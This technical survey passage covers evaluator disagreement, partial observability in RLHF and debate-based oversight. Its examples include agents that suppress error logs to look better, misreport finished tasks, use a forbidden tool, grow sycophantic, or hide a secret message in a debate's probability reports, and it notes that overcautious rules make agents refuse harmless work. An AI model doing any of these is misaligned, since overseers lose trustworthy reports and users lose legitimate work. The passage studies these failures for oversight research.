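Shirali and colleagues suggest instead learning a separate reward for each type and averaging them, which uses every answer. The fifth person's loss of 10 is hard to measure precisely, because under the Bradley-Terry model she would choose deletion only once in 22,000 answers. But the agent's decision depends only on whether she loses more than the 4 that the others gain in total. If she lost exactly 4, she would choose deletion about 1.8% of the time, so if she never chose it in 165 independent answers, that would be good evidence that she loses more.

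Response times may also help, because they carry information about how strong a preference is. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use them to adapt a reward model to a new person from a few examples. They prove that one simple kind of transformer can't do this from choices alone, but this doesn't rule out other ways of learning a person's reward from choices.

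### Why a vote is split

A 50–50 vote can mean that everyone is unsure, that evaluators are split into two firmly opposed camps, or that nobody has a preference but they had to pick something on the form. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) works out which of these explanations different kinds of feedback can tell apart.

They count an answer in favor as +1, an answer against as −1, and "neither" as 0. A person's lean is their average answer if they could give it many times. Three numbers then describe a question:

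- μ is the average lean across people.
- τ is the variance of the leans, which measures lasting disagreement between people.
- α is how often people would answer "neither" if the form allowed it.

When the form allows only yes or no, they assume that people with no preference choose at random. The share of yes votes is then (1 + μ)/2, so anonymous votes determine μ exactly. All they reveal about the other two numbers is that

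α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

A 70–30 vote gives μ = 0.4. That leaves α anywhere from 0 to 0.6, and τ could be as high as 0.84.

Asking the same person twice reveals τ, the lasting disagreement between people. Suppose the vote splits 70–30, so two different people disagree 42% of the time, and the same person gives two different answers 12% of the time. Then τ is twice the difference between these rates, or 0.6, and most of the split comes from people who really do differ. If people also contradicted themselves 42% of the time, τ would be zero. Letting people answer "neither" reveals α directly, so combining repeats with this option determines all three numbers.

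Saravanan and colleagues then suggest a response to each kind of split. If α is high, the system should ask more questions or hold back. If α is low and τ is high, it should treat people differently according to what they want. If both are low, it can treat the disagreement as noise and average it away. A designer has to choose the cutoffs for "high".

Guaranteeing the right choice of response requires many answers. Suppose τ and α are each at least 0.1 away from their cutoffs, and we want to choose correctly on one question with 95% probability. The formulas require about 61,300 ordinary votes, 15,300 pairs of repeated answers and 960 answers with "neither" allowed, which would take about 260 hours at ten seconds an answer. In simulations with slightly wider margins, 512 ordinary votes per question and at most 64 each of the other two kinds were enough to choose reliably.

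The method assumes that a person's two answers are independent given their lean. Someone who remembers a mistaken answer and repeats it will look like someone with a firm opinion, which makes the estimate of τ too high. Spacing the questions out or rewording them should reduce this.

Asking each evaluator the same question repeatedly also can't show whether they disagree because of values or knowledge. The person who knows about the auditor will refuse to let the agent delete the spreadsheet every time, and so will a colleague who likes to keep records. Telling everyone about the auditor and asking again can separate the two explanations. If the others now refuse too, the disagreement was about facts, and the original majority was wrong by its own standards.

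### Whose objection counts

A ranking can also hide agreement, because people who prefer different options may still accept some of the same ones. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), Chua, Lee and colleagues asked 20 people in Malaysia to judge chatbot responses to questions on which local views might differ. For example, a question about the year of independence could refer to Malaya in 1957 or to the formation of Malaysia in 1963. For each of 107 prompts, three participants marked each of three responses as acceptable or not.

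For 85 of the prompts (79%), a majority accepted at least two responses. Training toward a single winner would keep only one of those responses. Chua and colleagues see the discarded responses as evidence of several coexisting points of view. Some of the written explanations do suggest different points of view, but the 79% doesn't show that people fall into distinct groups. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if each rating were an independent draw with that probability, we would expect a similar figure, about 80%.

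The study still supports asking evaluators whether each option is acceptable rather than which one is best. A constraint has to describe everything the agent may do, and an agent that treats the second-best option as forbidden will refuse a lot of harmless work.

With separate yes-or-no judgments, someone still has to decide how many objections should block an act. Suppose each of five evaluators wrongly objects to 5% of permitted acts and misses 20% of real violations, all independently:

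| Objections needed to block an act | Permitted acts blocked | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|
| One (anyone may veto) | 22.6% | 0.03% |
| Two | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Three (majority) | 0.1% | 5.8% |

The best argument for a veto is that one person may know something the others don't, or may be the only one who stands to lose. It suits acts that can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file, especially if the agent can ask about a blocked act instead of abandoning it. But a veto blocks more permitted acts as the number of evaluators grows, and with 20 evaluators it would block 64% of them.

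A majority rule is best when all evaluators judge the same question with the same information and are right more often than not. Adding evaluators then reduces both kinds of error, and no single person can block an act by exaggerating. However, a majority rule offers little protection to someone in the minority, even if they would lose far more than the others gain.

CoCoRL searches among mixtures of demonstrated policies because mixtures of safe policies are safe, but this can fail when a majority vote decides which policies are safe. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla each let the agent delete their own files, up to an average of 0.4 files per run. One policy deletes one of Ann's files per run, and another deletes one of Ben's. Each policy passes the vote because only one person objects to it. An agent that alternates between them deletes an average of 0.5 of Ann's files and 0.5 of Ben's per run,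 so Ann and Ben both object and the mixture fails the vote. If any one person could veto a policy, CoCoRL would still be safe, because each person's limit would be one more constraint.

A third rule chooses the option under which the worst-off group does best. The best argument for it is that it accounts for the size of a loss and can protect a minority from serious harm without letting that minority block everything. But it requires comparing how well off different groups are, which comparisons between options don't show.

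The agent's decision can depend on where we set zero on each person's reward scale, even though this doesn't change anyone's choices. Suppose four people each gain 1 if the agent deletes old versions without asking, a fifth loses 0.1, and the agent picks the option that is better for whoever is worst off. If we set everyone's reward for asking to 0, the lowest reward is −0.1 under deletion and 0 under asking, so the agent should ask. If we instead set everyone's reward for their favorite outcome to 0, the lowest reward is −0.1 under deletion and −1 under asking, so the agent should delete.

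Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' rewards avoid this ambiguity, and they regard the plain average as the natural choice. For a constraint, direct labels can also help, because they can locate each group's limit and use it as a common zero. The units remain a problem, because a group that answers carelessly will seem to care less than it does. Shirali and colleagues also acknowledge that choosing a rule is a social question as well as a technical one.

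Often nobody needs to combine the judgments. If Ann's rule covers her files and Ben's covers his, the agent can follow each rule where it applies, but it still needs a common rule for files they share.

### How much communication agreement takes

Some theoretical work suggests that disagreement makes learning or coordination extremely resource-intensive, but two of the steepest bounds are unsound. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) argues that even a tiny departure from the Bradley-Terry model raises the number of comparisons needed to rank n items from roughly n log n to n². The proof derives a bound of ln(n)/(4γ²), where γ is the size of the departure, but then treats it as n²/γ². For 1,000 items, this overstates the derived bound by a factor of about 580,000. The bound also falls as γ grows, so it would imply that larger departures from the model require fewer comparisons.

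Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much N agents, human or artificial, must communicate to agree on M tasks. They agree on a task if, with probability at least 1 − δ, their estimates of its value differ by no more than ε. Nayebi's lower bound is that for some sets of tasks, any method needs a number of bits of at least the order of

MN² · log(1/ε)

In the example behind the bound, each agent has a private number for every task, and the value of a task is the scaled sum of these numbers. Two agents who lack only each other's numbers need to exchange about log₂((1 − δ)/(2ε)) bits, which is 5.6 bits for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. Nayebi multiplies this by the number of pairs. With 100 agents, the 4,950 pairs need about 27,600 bits per task.

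The multiplication is a mistake, because one message can help many pairs at once. One agent can collect the numbers, add them up and send everyone the total. To keep all 100 estimates within 0.01 of each other, the other agents can each send 13 bits and receive 20, or about 3,300 bits altogether. This method generally needs on the order of N · log(N/ε) bits per task, so the N² in the bound is wrong even for Nayebi's own example. The argument for two agents supports a weaker bound on the order of N · log(1/ε), since every agent has to exchange some information with the rest.

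The factor of M depends on the tasks being unrelated. In Nayebi's construction, an agent can't use what it knows about one task to learn anything about another. But people who agree on a general rule for deleting files don't have to negotiate again over each file. The amount of feedback needed would grow with the number of files only if people had separate, unpredictable objections to each one.

Nayebi also proves an upper bound on the number of messages needed, which includes the term MN²D, where D is the largest number of possible states in any task. For a task described by twenty yes-or-no conditions, D is about a million. The bound shows that one particular method could be slow, but not that every method must be. Two agents with the same prior beliefs can agree after on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, however many states there are.

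These results assume that the agents, unlike real evaluators, reason perfectly and know what information the others could have. They also measure only whether people agree, not whether they are right. If none of the five people had heard about the auditor, they could all wrongly agree at once to delete the spreadsheet.

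## When evaluators share the same mistake

Asking fifty more people who haven't heard about the auditor would only produce more wrong answers, because extra labels reduce random error but not a mistake everyone makes.

Suppose 10% of an agent's runs break the deletion rule, but four in ten of these violations leave no trace in the log that evaluators read. If the evaluators make no other mistakes, they will label about 6% of runs as violations. With n labeled runs, the mean squared error of their estimate is

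(0.10 − 0.06)² + (0.06 × 0.94)/n

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. The typical error (the square root of the total) is 4.7 percentage points with 100 labels and 4.0 with 10,000. Beyond about 35 labels, most of the squared error comes from bias. With 10,000 labels, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 5.5% to 6.5% and exclude the true rate.

Adding evaluators to each run doesn't help much either. When five evaluators each missed 20% of violations independently, giving each a veto left only 0.03% undetected. Suppose instead that 15% of violations leave no trace in the log and each evaluator overlooks about 6% of the rest. Each evaluator still misses about 20%, but all five together miss 15%. High agreement between evaluators wouldn't reveal the problem, because people who read the same log tend to agree about it.

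Raters can also share mistakes for reasons other than missing information. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that labeling conditions push many raters in the same direction. Shared help can also lead raters to the same mistake. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes two questions that all three unassisted raters got right and all three AI-assisted raters got wrong.

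Training can turn a small shared bias into a large one. Suppose that 55% of the time, evaluators choose a response that agrees with a user's false belief over one that corrects it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this gives agreement a reward advantage of 0.2. Suppose also that the original model agrees half the time, and that training penalizes departures from that model with strength τ = 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.2/0.1), or 7.4, so the trained model agrees 88% of the time.

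Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this result. In their experiments, such reward advantages were common and changed behavior in every configuration they considered. The shift also depends on how uncertain the original model was. If it agreed with the false belief 0.1% of the time, the same training would raise this to only 0.7%.

### An evaluator who reads only the log

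Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model an evaluator who sees only part of what happened. From her observations o, such as the lines in a log, she forms a belief B(s′ | o), which gives a probability to each run s′ that might have produced them. She then judges the actual run s by the return she expects:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) · G(s′)

The sum covers all possible runs, and G is the true return. The evaluator's comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model, but with G_obs in place of G. If each run always produces the same observations, a learner that assumes she saw everything will learn G_obs, and more comparisons will only make its estimate of G_obs more precise.

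In the main example, an agent installs graphics drivers, for a reward of 1, and then tries to install CUDA, software for computing on graphics cards. Success adds 10 to the reward and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, so that a failed installation leaves nothing in the log. The evaluator dislikes this, so a hidden failure subtracts an extra r.

A log that shows only the drivers could mean that the agent stopped there or that it hid a failure. Let p be the probability the evaluator gives to a hidden failure. With r = 1 and p = 0.5, the outcomes are:

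| What happened | What the log shows | True return | Return the evaluator expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | Both installations | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error logged | Drivers and an error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | Drivers only | −5 | −2 |
| Agent stopped after the drivers | Drivers only | 1 | −2 |

In general, the drivers-only log looks worth 1 − p(5 + r) to her, and a visible failure looks worth −4. Hiding therefore wins when

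p < 5/(5 + r)

With r = 1, honest logging is the better choice for the agent only if the evaluator is more than 83% sure that a drivers-only log conceals a failure. If the installation works half the time, honest logging has an expected return of 3.5 and hiding has 3.0. But with p = 0.5, the evaluator values hiding at 4.5, so training selects it. In simulations, the trained agents switched between hiding and honest logging exactly where the formula predicts.

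Current agents also give misleading reports. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested nine models on 477 high-pressure task variants and found agents that reported finishing after a failed execution or left out known limitations. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), an agent that couldn't find a drug's dose reported a specific number anyway, and only its execution log showed the failed search. These examples match the model's prediction, but they don't show that training on partial observations caused the behavior.

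### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The evaluator overestimates a run when G_obs is higher than G and underestimates it when G_obs is lower. Lang and colleagues use the average size of these errors to define two failures. Compared with the truly best policy, a policy shows

- deceptive inflation if it increases the average overestimate and looks better to the evaluator
- overjustification if it reduces the average underestimate but has a lower true return.

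Neither definition requires the agent to intend to mislead. In the CUDA example, hiding errors is deceptive inflation because the evaluator overestimates that policy by 1.5 on average and never overestimates honest logging.

Making the evaluator more suspicious can cause overjustification instead. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after the drivers and earn 1. If the evaluator is 90% sure that an agent with a drivers-only log is hiding a failure, she values stopping at −4.4. She values attempting the installation with full logging at −2.5, which is its true value. The agent therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding anything. When the chance of success is below one third but above zero, no level of suspicion leads this kind of training to the right policy.

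Both failures can also arise when success leaves no log entry. In a second example, a successful installation of NumPy is logged only if the agent turns on verbose logging, which the evaluator dislikes. The best policy is to install NumPy without verbose logging. If the installation has a 50% chance of success and verbose logging carries a penalty of 1, the agent skips the installation when the evaluator thinks a missing entry means success with a probability above 30%. Below 30%, the agent installs NumPy with verbose logging on.

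Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of the two failures occurs whenever training selects a suboptimal policy that looks better than every optimal one, provided that a given run always produces the same observations. The selected policy has a higher apparent return than an optimal policy but a lower true return, so its apparent return minus its true return is larger. This difference equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The selected policy must therefore have a larger average overestimate, which is deceptive inflation, a smaller average underestimate, which is overjustification, or both.

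### When the evaluator's beliefs are known

A learner that knows the evaluator's beliefs can look for returns that explain her choices given what she thought had happened. Several sets of returns may still fit, because her choices stay the same if we add a constant to every return or make any change that averages to zero under her belief for every possible log.

In the CUDA example, the log of a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. If the evaluator considers the two cases equally likely, her choices reveal only the average of their rewards. Her choices are consistent with a reward of 10 for each, but also with 0 for success with normal logging and 20 for success with errors suppressed. An agent that learned the second pair would suppress errors. Unlike potential shaping, this ambiguity can change which policy is best.

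Lang and colleagues tested four settings with a simulated evaluator who had a limited view. A learner that ignored this limit chose the wrong policy in all four, while one that knew the evaluator's beliefs chose the right policy in three. The researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. The remaining failure was due to ambiguity, since more than one return fit the feedback. In another example, some of the returns that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than ignoring the evaluator's limited view would. The NumPy example has no such ambiguity, and the researchers prove that in such cases a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred return.

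### Complete and covering belief models

Lang and Forré (2025) point out in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* that people don't form probabilities over entire runs. In their model, an evaluator thinks in terms of features, such as "this code has a vulnerability". Her score is the sum of the features' rewards, each multiplied by how strongly she believes the feature is present. The true return is the same sum with the features' actual strengths in place of her beliefs.

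A belief model is complete if an evaluator's scores, together with her known beliefs, determine the return of every possible run. This holds whenever the actual features of any run are a linear combination of the features she believed she saw across her observations.

For example, suppose an evaluator reviews four pieces of code, one of which has a vulnerability she doesn't notice. Her scores then fit any reward for vulnerabilities, even a positive one. Adding a piece whose vulnerability she notices makes the model complete.

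Suppose an evaluator values valid code at 1 and a vulnerability at −10. She reviews two pieces of valid code, each with a vulnerability, but notices only one of the vulnerabilities. She gives that piece a score of −9 and the other a score of 1. A learner that is told which vulnerability she noticed will infer the correct value of −10. If the learner instead treats both as noticed and fits the scores by least squares, it will infer −5. If she misses nine vulnerabilities in ten, it will infer −1, no matter how many pieces she reviews.

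A designer may not need to know an evaluator's exact beliefs. One belief model covers another if it can reproduce every combination of true returns and evaluator scores that the other allows. If a model covers the true one and is also complete, fitting it to the evaluator's scores gives the right return. A covering model is always at least as ambiguous as the true one.

In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a robot hand has to press a button on a small grid, and the evaluator can't see how far up the hand or the button is. A model with a separate reward for every position covers the evaluator's beliefs but is incomplete, because a reward of 1 in one position and −1 in its mirror image would cancel out in her scores. Requiring mirror images to have the same reward makes the model complete.

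Lang and Forré doubt that anyone can model people's real beliefs precisely, since nobody has an explicit list of the features they use. They propose taking the features and beliefs from the internal representations of a capable AI model. That model would have to overlook whatever the evaluator overlooks, so they suggest prompting it to think like a typical evaluator or using an earlier, less capable version. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal and report no experiments. One difficulty is that a model may imitate a person's answers while representing the truth internally.

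A complete model also requires evaluators to notice every relevant kind of harm at least some of the time, unless the designer already knows something about the rewards.

### Violations labeled as compliance

When evaluators can't see a violation, they label the run as compliant. The earlier bound of 1,690 labels for the deletion rule then guarantees agreement with their labels, not with the true rule. Suppose 4% of cases are violations that leave no trace, and one of the candidate rules fits all the labels. With 95% probability, the learned rule will disagree with the labels on at most 1% of cases, so it must be wrong about at least 3%. Training an agent on this rule can make violations that leave no trace more common than they were in the sample, because nothing discourages them.

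Better information can reduce error far more than a larger sample. At ten seconds each, the 10,000 labels in the first example take about 28 hours and leave an error of 4 points. If a full inspection takes five minutes and reveals every violation, 333 inspections fit in the same time and give a typical error of 1.6 points. About 56 inspections, which take under five hours, would match the accuracy of an unlimited number of quick labels. A few reliable labels can also help correct the rest. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) reports that using clean human labels to correct a biased AI judge works better than mixing the two.

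In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when evaluators see the consequences before they judge. They trained chatbots to advise shoppers, with a larger language model playing the shopper and evaluator, and collected 11,000 comparisons for each task. When the evaluator judged right after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training, but the true value of the purchases fell below zero. One chatbot claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. When the evaluator first saw a simulated outcome of the purchase, satisfaction and true value both rose. A study with human participants also found that training with simulated outcomes improved both.

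In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that answered questions by searching but could also use a forbidden tool that gave them the answers. The table shows how often three small language models used this tool.

| Training | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Reward for the final answer | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
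| The same, plus general safety feedback | 99.9% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Fixed critic that sees the whole run | 48.0% | 97.3% | 24.8% |
| Critic trained alongside the agent | 0% | 0% | 0% |

General safety feedback didn't help, and the critic needed both access to the whole run and training in how to use it. With the trained critic, the agents answered 38% to 47% of questions correctly without the tool, compared with 16% to 33% before training. A 3-billion-parameter critic worked equally well on the 8-billion-parameter agent.

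In this method, another model checks the critic's accusations against the record. Li and colleagues prove that the method can tolerate some errors by this checker if the penalties are large enough. The checker's expected score must still be off by less than half the score for a correct accusation, even in the case it judges worst. When they removed the check that quoted evidence appears in the record, their estimate of the error exceeded this limit and the agents used the forbidden tool 99.9% of the time. In a separate role-playing test, agents trained with the full method still deceived users 6% to 9% of the time.

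These critics were language models, and people may do worse with the same records. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of correct assessments. These errors were detectable, unlike violations that leave no trace, so adding experts could help. If three experts made mistakes independently and a flag from any one of them counted, they would catch 82% of the errors but also raise false alarms on 27% of the correct assessments.

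## Debate and proofs that need few human judgments

Suppose a company has settled its deletion rule, and an agent reorganizes the shared drive in about a million steps. A person who spent ten seconds checking each step against the rule would need about 2,900 hours, however well she knew the rule. Applying a standard to one hard case takes human work beyond what was needed to learn it. The company collects its 1,690 labels for the rule with twenty possible conditions once, but it has to repeat the checking for every job.

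Debate and related proof methods reduce the human judgment needed to apply a standard, but they don't supply the standard itself. If nobody has decided whether "clean the folder" covers files that colleagues share, arguments about what the agent did won't settle that question. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be central to scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems whose work people can't fully check. Most existing oversight protocols take the standard as given.

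### Checking one step in a million

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge picks the winner. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the judge has to read. Its measure, debate query complexity, is the fewest bits the judge can read, from the case and the transcript together, and still reach the right verdict whenever the debater with the right answer argues well.

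Suppose a program could work out from the log whether the agent ever broke the rule, using 2²⁰ (about a million) logic operations that each combine two bits into one. Alice, an AI debater, claims that the agent never broke the rule, and Bob, another debater, claims that it did.

1. Alice writes out the result of every operation.
2. Bob points to an operation whose result doesn't follow from its inputs, or to the final result if that is a 1, meaning "rule broken".
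3. The judge reads which operation Bob chose (20 bits), Alice's result for it (1 bit) and its two inputs (2 bits). Bob wins if the objection holds, and otherwise Alice wins.

For a computation with S operations, the judge reads

log₂(S) + 3

bits, which is 23 here. If the agent broke no rule, Alice can write the correct results, and Bob has nothing to point to. If the agent did break the rule, a correct computation ends in 1. Alice must then either write that 1 or get some operation wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice can't misquote the log, because the judge reads log entries directly. (A violation that left no trace in the log would still escape.)

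The judge can't read many fewer bits than this. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, can read at most 2^ℓ − 1 different positions across all possible debates. If the answer can depend on any of the log's n bits, those positions must include all n, so ℓ must be at least log₂(n), or about 20 for a log of a million bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that choosing positions at random saves at most about three bits, even if the judge may be wrong a third of the time.

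They also conclude that a million-bit input needs only around 20 queries however complex the problem is, which is stronger than what they prove, because 20 is only the lower bound. Their formula gives 43 queries if the computation takes n² operations and 63 if it takes n³, which are still small numbers.

The judge needs to read only a logarithmic number of bits for exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, the class a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the input and a polynomial amount of advice that depends only on the input's length. To cover the whole class, the proof extends cross-examination to the judge's reasoning. Alice writes out how the judge would reason after reading the entire debate, and Bob points to a mistake in it.

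Twenty of the 23 bits are an address, and anyone can check the other three against a table of logic operations, so the 23 bits do not represent 23 human judgments. Human judgment is needed when a step depends on a question like "would the user have minded?", and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how such questions change the count.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024) counts the human judgments needed and proves that, under certain assumptions, the number stays constant however long the computation is. The constant can be large when people's answers vary at random. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) sets out the version for that case. To settle a dispute over how often people would say yes to a question, the judge collects 192d² · ln(100) answers to it, where d = 150K. K is defined so that if every probability of a yes shifts by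 at most x, the probability of the final result shifts by at most Kx. Even with K = 1, this comes to about 20 million answers, or 28 years of full-time work at ten seconds each. A tighter proof might well reduce this number.

### When nobody can find the flaw

The 23-bit result assumes that Bob can find any wrong step. Barnes (2020) pointed out that a dishonest debater may be able to build an argument with a flaw that an equally capable opponent can't locate. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a protocol in which Bob only needs to work out how strongly the conclusion depends on each part of an argument, not which part is false.

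In their example, a claim counts as true if most papers in a field are correct and support it. Suppose Alice says that 66 of the field's 99 papers meet both conditions. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking one she is wrong about.

Now suppose Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim. One false paper among the 50 would overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The protocol lets Bob object that this argument is too sensitive, and Alice then loses without anyone checking a paper.

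The measure behind this is fractional block sensitivity. Call a set of sub-claims overturning if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would change the conclusion. Give each sub-claim a weight tᵢ ≥ 0 so that the weights in every overturning set add up to at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible total:

ρ = min Σᵢ tᵢ

Bob picks sub-claim i with probability tᵢ/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, the sub-claims she got wrong form an overturning set, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. With 66 of 99 papers, each of the 66 has weight 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 4. With 50 of 99, each of the 50 has weight 1, so ρ is 50.

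Hard constraints have high sensitivity. The claim that an agent had permission for every one of 1,000 deletions fails if a single one lacked it, so its sensitivity is 1,000. A soft constraint has much lower sensitivity when the number of violations is well below the limit. If the rule tolerates 50 violations and Alice admits to 20, the claim fails only if at least 31 of the other 980 deletions were also violations, which gives a sensitivity of about 32. Spot checks are therefore suited to rules that tolerate some violations, but checking a rule that allows none still requires an opponent who can find the violation.

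A sub-claim may itself be too hard for a person to judge, in which case Alice breaks it down further. Suppose she does this for five levels, with 99 sub-claims each time and a sensitivity of 4. Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of staying on a false claim at each level, so each run has at least a 1 in 4⁵, or 1 in 1,024, chance of ending at a false claim that a person can check. About 3,070 runs give a 95% chance of catching Alice. At ten seconds each, that is under nine hours of judging. Judging the full tree would mean answering 99⁵ final questions, about 9.5 billion. With a sensitivity of 50 at every level, the chance of ending at a false claim could be as low as 1 in 50⁵, or 1 in 312.5 million, per run.

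An honest Alice always wins if the human answers are right and she can find a breakdown with low enough sensitivity. Bob's sampling works against any dishonest strategy. An earlier protocol, prover-estimator debate (2025), covered the same problems but guaranteed correct results only on average over many questions. In that protocol, Bob's winning strategy could also depend on Alice's in complicated ways.

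Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box, meaning that it can ask for answers but can't inspect how people arrive at them. Suppose every breakdown in a tree of depth d has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and the final questions are all different. A checker that may be wrong with probability at most ε then needs at least

(1 − 2ε)ρᵈ

answers. However the checker spreads its m questions over the tree, some set of changed answers would reverse the conclusion, and the checker has at most an m/ρᵈ chance of asking about any of them. For ρ = 4, d = 5 and ε = 0.05, the bound is about 922, not far below 3,070.

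This bound counts Bob's questions along with the judge's. If Bob has an accurate model of how people would answer, Bob can search on his own and show the judge a single false claim. Li and colleagues note that doubly-efficient debate would need only one answer from the judge here, but the debaters would have to work through the entire tree.

### One AI instead of two

Debate needs two AI systems of similar ability and a reason for one of them to be truthful. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that this is realistic and study proofs by a single AI. However, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) proved that no such proof system works for all computations that use black-box answers. The obstacle, as with the 50 of 99 papers, is that someone has to check every answer if the result depends on all of them.

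Chen and colleagues therefore look at ε-robust computations, whose result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the human answers change. In their most efficient protocol for these, the AI first commits to its full list of questions and answers with a cryptographic hash, so it can't change them later. It then proves that its result follows from the list, and a person checks a few random entries. If ε is 5% and more than 5% of the answers are false, 59 checks have a 95% chance of finding a false one. If 5% or fewer are false, the result is still right. The number of checks is on the order of 1/ε, however long the computation is.

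A computation has to be robust for every possible input. A simple majority vote isn't robust if any case could come out 50 to 49, even if the current one is 66 to 33. The sensitivity protocol depends only on the answers Alice gives in the current case. Chen and colleagues suggest making a computation robust by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority. Both methods require more answers.

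Their other protocol needs only one answer if the black box follows a low-degree polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at few points, so a check at one random point will almost certainly expose a false one. This works for a database, which a programmer can extend into a polynomial. It seems a poor fit for people, because the random point usually won't correspond to a real question that a person could judge.

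| Protocol | Human answers | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-examination | Not counted (the judge reads log₂(S) + 3 bits) | The honest debater can find any wrong step |
| Sensitivity-based debate | On the order of ρᵈ, from Bob and the judge together | An honest Alice can break every claim down with a sensitivity of at most ρ |
| Single AI, robust computation | On the order of 1/ε | Wrong answers to a share ε of the questions never change the result, and the AI can't break the cryptography |
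| Single AI, polynomial answers | 1 | The answers follow a low-degree polynomial, and the AI can't break the cryptography |

Both single-AI protocols also require a full description of the computation at the start, while a debater can break a claim down as the debate goes on. For robust computations, Chen and colleagues have slower protocols that don't depend on cryptography.

### Right verdicts that carry a message

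Holland and colleagues show that a debate can reach the right verdict and still influence the judge in unintended ways. For example, a debater can correctly prove that a bridge is unsafe using evidence chosen to suggest that the owner neglected maintenance, even though the question was only about safety.

In their simplest example, an AI must return any marked item from a list. Three-quarters of the marked items lie in one half of the list, and a hidden fact determines which half. An AI that picks a marked item at random is always correct, yet its answer points to the half with more marked items 75% of the time.

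They then analyze doubly-efficient debate, in which Alice reports a probability for each step and Bob objects to reports that are too far off. Alice can shift every report slightly up or down to signal a secret yes or no. If the shift is Δ and the debate has T steps, the information the judge receives grows at least in proportion to Δ²T until the secret is fully revealed. Alice's chance of winning hardly changes as long as Δ is below 1/(16d). With K = 1, this limit is 1/2,400, so the signal would take millions of steps to become clear. Ordinary arguments are a bigger worry, because a debater who chooses which true facts to present has far more freedom than one who makes small changes to probabilities.

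As a partial remedy, Bob may also object to the average error over the last W steps. This catches shifts as small as 1/(d√W), so a 100-step window catches shifts a tenth the size of those a one-step window catches, but the verifier has more to audit. The check catches only steady shifts in one direction. Alice could send the same message by raising odd-numbered reports and lowering even-numbered ones for "yes", and doing the reverse for "no", which would keep the average error near zero.

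These results assume that Bob is honest and that people's answers are independent draws, even when the same question is repeated. The leakage result also requires every step to be uncertain, with probabilities between 1% and 99%.

### When the small answers are wrong

The protocols in the table all assume that the human answers the small questions correctly. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, lists "good human input" as a condition separate from the other problems that debate has to solve.

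Even small error rates make the result unreliable. In the five-level example, Alice loses if the person contradicts any one of about 3,070 final answers. If the person makes one mistake in 1,000, an honest Alice has a 95% chance of losing. With a 1% error rate, the person would contradict an honest Alice in about 31 of the runs and might contradict a dishonest one in only about 34. Telling them apart with 95% confidence would take about 120,000 runs, even if we knew the error rate exactly.

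The single-AI protocol for robust computations is less sensitive to errors. With a 1% error rate, 59 checks would wrongly reject an honest AI 45% of the time. Making 160 checks and allowing up to four mismatches would keep the chances of rejecting an honest AI and accepting a dishonest one both below 5%. This fix is easy because the gap between 1% and 5% is wide, whereas five levels of debate shrink the gap to a tenth of a percentage point.

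Li and colleagues advise suspicion of any argument that depends on fuzzy human judgments and would collapse if one of them changed. But even an argument whose conclusion would survive several mistaken judgments can lose a debate. If 66 of 99 papers are in favor, the conclusion that most are in favor survives 16 mistakes, yet Alice still loses if the debate ends on one answer that the person gets wrong.

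A dishonest Bob can also steer toward final questions the person would misjudge, instead of sampling at random. If the person would misjudge one in 1,000 of the 9.5 billion final questions, Bob has about 9.5 million to choose from. Asking more people helps only if they don't share the mistake.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) accounts for human error in its guarantees. They depend on two limits: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Anyone using the guarantees has to measure both rates for their application first.

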